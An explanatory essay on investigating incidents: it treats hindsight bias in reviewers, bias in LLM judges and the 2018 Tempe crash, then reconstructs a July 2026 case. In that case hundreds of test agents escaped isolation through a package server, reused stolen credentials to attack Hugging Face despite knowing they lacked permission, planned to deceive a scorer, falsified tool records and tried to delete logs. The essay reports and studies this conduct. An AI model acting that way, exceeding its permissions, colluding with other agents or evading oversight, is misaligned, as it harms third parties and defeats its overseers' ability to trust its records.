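Warning people about hindsight bias does not seem to work. In one version of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial, the judge told students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways the events could have turned out differently. The city was found liable by 56% of these students, compared with 58% of those who heard no such instructions. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite failed attempts to reduce the bias by urging people to try harder or by rewarding unbiased answers. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects overall.

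More specific measures do better. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, told online participants about a farmer who renovated her workers' kitchens instead of installing flood barriers. In one version nothing happened, and in the other a flood killed a worker and two children. The flood made participants rate the farmer as more negligent, by 0.61 standard deviations. The researchers then tried three remedies on this story and on another about a speeding driver:

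- Participants estimated the risk before learning the ending. In the flood story, the effect on negligence fell only to 0.46, and across both stories the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.
- Participants read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened. There was no longer a detectable effect on estimates of the risk or on negligence in either story.
- An expert stated that the chance of a flood had been 5%. This also removed any detectable effect on risk estimates and negligence, although more than half of the participants still put the risk above 5%.

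The results for the third remedy are good evidence for telling reviewers how often a warning was harmless. But Kneer and Skoczeń caution that expert estimates have a strong influence, so a wrong figure could badly mislead reviewers. The results for the second remedy support showing reviewers similar runs with different endings, though nobody in these experiments read agent logs. The second remedy may have worked better than Kamin and Rachlinski's instructions because participants were shown a specific alternative. In earlier studies that reduced the bias, people had to write down reasons for other outcomes, which the shop could also require.

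Reviewers should still write down their estimates before learning the outcome, despite the weak result for early estimates. The outcome can't affect an estimate made before the reviewer knows it, so the investigator should report that estimate and not ask for a new judgment at the end. The estimate needs to be in writing because learning the outcome can distort the reviewer's memory of it. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, for events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave.

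Hiding the outcome should work best because it removes the source of the bias, but it is often impractical. Everyone at a small shop may know about the double refund, and any expert will have heard of a famous incident.

### Language models as reviewers

Investigators already use language models to read long agent logs, as they did in July 2026. A model can read far more sessions than a person, but it may have similar biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a test for hindsight bias, which measures whether a model's estimates shift towards the true answer after the model is given it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as a known fault that AI judges ignore errors in reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct, which resembles outcome bias. Such a judge might approve an agent's reckless decision to issue a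 refund because the refund turned out to be owed.

An AI judge can be swayed by a false assessment even when it has access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two copies of a judge that checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false assessment, supposedly from an expert, and it failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. Telling an AI reviewer that a session "caused an incident" could plausibly have a similar effect.

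Warnings about bias may work as poorly on models as they do on people. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores influence AI judges. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence, though they were tested on only one model and one task.

None of these studies tested an AI reviewer on the same agent log with a good ending and a bad one. The shop could run this test by copying Caplan and colleagues' design. It would pick 50 old sessions, write a second ending for each, and have the model rate the agent's decision in every version, each in a separate session. If the ratings change with the ending, the shop should hide endings from the model.

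Hiding the outcome is much easier with a model than with a person. A new session contains nothing from earlier ones, so the shop can give the model only the frozen context, and the model is unlikely to have seen a private refund dispute in training. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) reports that a related technique, self-blinding, makes language models less biased. Hiding the outcome works less well for a widely reported incident, which the model may have learned about in training or may find with a search tool. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that an AI judge's performance depends more on how developers connect it to the task than on which model they choose, so an investigator should record exactly what the AI reviewer received, as they would for the agent under review.

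## Two reconstructions of real incidents

After a fatal crash in 2018, investigators could determine how a self-driving test car had classified a pedestrian at each moment, to a tenth of a second. Investigators of a 2026 cyberattack by AI agents could read the agents' reasoning, but they had no equally clear record of what each agent had recognised.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in November 2019. The car had recorded how its software classified each object and the path the software predicted for it.

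| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
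| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to stop the car reacting to false alarms. The car began to slow down 0.2 seconds before impact.

The record showed the NTSB that the sensors had detected Herzberg. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time its classification of her changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. As with the fraud warning on line 52, the system had the information but did not pass it to the step that needed it.

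The NTSB could not tell from the software's log why the operator failed to brake, so it used video from inside the car and records of a television programme streaming to her phone. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

### An attack by agents under test

Uber's engineers had chosen the categories in advance, so investigators could look up the classification. A language model's log has no such field.

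In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to obtain a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

The fullest study of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

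OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they discovered they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board between 8 and 13 July. On 10 July, an agent that called itself 38148c found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them. The next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private files. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

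### The victim's record

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but does not name the model, because the company did not know which one it was. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

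Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* replays 17,613 actions, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Most of this record came from logs that Hugging Face was lucky to find. The agents had taken over an outside computer as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack, according to a company summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face then compared those logs with its own.

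The logs contained commands but no reasoning, so Hugging Face had to infer the motive. It concluded that "the agent" had wanted to steal the test's solutions, referring to a single agent although hundreds took part. Hugging Face could establish in detail what the attackers had done and which files they had reached, but it had only indirect evidence of what they believed.

The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. While looking into a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an online storage account that its agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Any one of these matches could have been a coincidence, but together they were strong evidence of a connection.

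### Tracing who had read a message

Inside OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, since agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The reassembled entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long.

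They identified a message's author by searching the transcripts for the action that had posted it. To find its readers, they had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out, from each stretch of transcript, the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. Software then matched the two lists. A message counted as read only if the agent responded to it in some way, so the method misses messages that were in an agent's context but drew no response.

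In one exchange, an agent that had gained access to someone else's email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. The agent 38148c read the request, reasoned that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and posted a veto. The first agent then reasoned, "Clear VETO, do not email." The message, the reasoning and the decision all agree, which is much better evidence that the first agent took the veto into account than any one of them alone.

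Tracing also corrected a mistake. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the board, was a stage in a project. They learned that it was an agent's name only when they had fuller data.

### Testing whether the record was complete

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to its author. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25%. Most of the agents responsible for the attack were therefore missing from the evidence.

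OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, by searching for every ExploitGym run that mentioned the board's address. Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(A more detailed breakdown in their appendix adds up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.) They concluded that agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first claim, because with one failure in 100, the true share could be as low as about 94.5% at the 95% confidence level.

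The test took little work compared with the rest of the inquiry and changed its course. The investigators needed the larger set to discover that agents had falsified some of their records. But the sample came from one message board, so it doesn't cover the conversations that agents held on other channels. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package server, a figure that Wijk and colleagues did not check carefully. The test also can't detect an agent that read the board but never posted.

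### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The order of events within one transcript is usually clear without timestamps, but an investigator comparing hundreds of agents needs them to tell whether one agent could have read another's message before acting.

Agents sometimes saw the real time, for instance when they ran a command that prints the date. Wijk and colleagues used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. For step *k* of the *n* steps between two known times *t₁* and *t₂*:

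estimated time = *t₁* + (*k* / *n*) × (*t₂* − *t₁*)

If an agent saw a timestamp of 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, one of 10:20, the method puts the tenth step at 10:05. That estimate is wrong if one of the steps was a command that ran for 15 minutes.

To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. Known times tend to cluster, so the trials over-represented the parts of the transcripts where times were easy to estimate.

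They therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Ten were at moments when an agent had seen the time, and the method's estimates for these were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not to tell which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart.

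### What the agents recognised

Some agents plainly knew that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but continued because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Explicit statements like these are strong evidence that an agent knew it lacked permission.

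It is less certain how many agents recognised this. Wijk and colleagues looked for such statements in only 10 to 30 transcripts. They found them often, and found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. It is reasonable to conclude that agents commonly recognised this, but not that all 700 did.

The recognition rarely changed what the agents did. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It held back from doing so but kept exploring. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. One of them wrote, "We can notify? No user."

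### A false belief about the test

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they didn't because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They seem to have got this idea from the published ExploitGym paper, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

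The evidence for this belief is unusually good because the agents acted on it even though doing so had some drawbacks for them. They warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags and called agents "poisoned" if they had seen their own. Some tried to delete their own logs. One reasoned that the "scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps".

The belief also changes the apparent motive for the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions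 or transcripts for about 30%.

The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's transcript might reveal how the scorer had treated it. The investigators' explanation is still more convincing, because the agents already had the flags. Hugging Face could not have known that from its own logs, where an agent searching for files about a test looks the same whether it wants the answers or the marking scheme.

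### Gaps and false entries

The agents' virtual machines sometimes reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that reasoned about seeing messages it had written but did not remember sending. An investigator who relied on the board alone would wrongly assume that this agent still remembered everything it had posted. The investigators estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. An unknown number of transcripts also end too early.

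At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool records that the agents falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler cases, and their search missed at least one case they knew about. A hash chain would not have helped, because the logging software accurately recorded the false data.

The falsified entries damage the record of what the agents did more than the record of what they knew. The agents could make a transcript show a command that had never run. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the method did not let an agent see output missing from its transcript, so the transcript still shows what reached the model.

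OpenAI's report describes attempts by the models to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This does not fully agree with the findings of Wijk and colleagues, who found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs or different attempts, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues' account is safer to rely on because it gives specific examples.

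The message board could have been altered too. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and by then agents had gained administrator access to the server. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from the final week.

### A model that nobody could question

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out counterfactual replay. Investigators could otherwise have restored an agent's context from shortly before it joined the attack, added a sentence saying that nobody would check how it had obtained the flag, and counted how often it still joined. Without the model, the claim that the false belief caused the attack depends on the agents' reasoning and behaviour.

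OpenAI built a related new evaluation that measures how often a model breaks into outside systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the instructions and scaffold from OpenAI's commercial products. The report does not name the model it tested or give the underlying rates. The result suggests that the lighter instructions used in testing made the behaviour more likely, but it can't show what any of the July agents would have done.

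Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts. OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, allowed them to publish only 30 word for word. They paraphrased others, sometimes marking phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. A paraphrase can make an agent's terse notes sound more deliberate than they were. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their editing decisions.

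### AI reviewers that took the agents' side

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only partly check. One AI reviewer left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

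The reviewers also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which was a subtler fault. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

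A reviewer that reads millions of tokens of an agent's reasoning may start to treat the agent's assumptions as facts, including the assumption that other agents can give permission. This error is different from outcome bias. It might help to have the reviewer judge each action against the original task instructions without seeing the agent's reasoning. The investigators got some improvement by changing their prompts.

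GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but doubt that they would have noticed. They would have done better to give at least some of the work to another company's model, as a check on the rest. The concern applies most to their negative findings, such as the near absence of attempts to deceive humans, because these depend on the reviewer reporting what it saw.

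### What people at OpenAI knew

OpenAI's report leaves out much that an investigator would want. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it omits the prompt given to the agents and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The report quotes a short message from May, in which an agent asked others for a missing file, but its example of a message hidden in a web address is hypothetical. Wijk and colleagues publish many messages from July, but only summarise the prompt: the agents were to use one specific flaw, and would fail if they used anything else. The exact wording would show how clearly OpenAI had told the agents where to stop.

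The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. Robert Morris was convicted, but he had released the worm himself. An appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents' recognition that they had no permission would help a prosecutor only if a court attributed it to the company.

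There is more evidence for a claim of carelessness. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
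- **5 July:** after the server failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led to a faster response. The dates show that, before the attack began, some employees knew the agents were breaking out of their limits, but do not show that anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July.

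The outside investigators could not consider whether OpenAI should have foreseen the incident. Their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and the quality of its own investigation, and they did not examine the earlier incidents in training. The only public account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI. A court would want the original alerts and the staff messages about them, especially those from 27 June.
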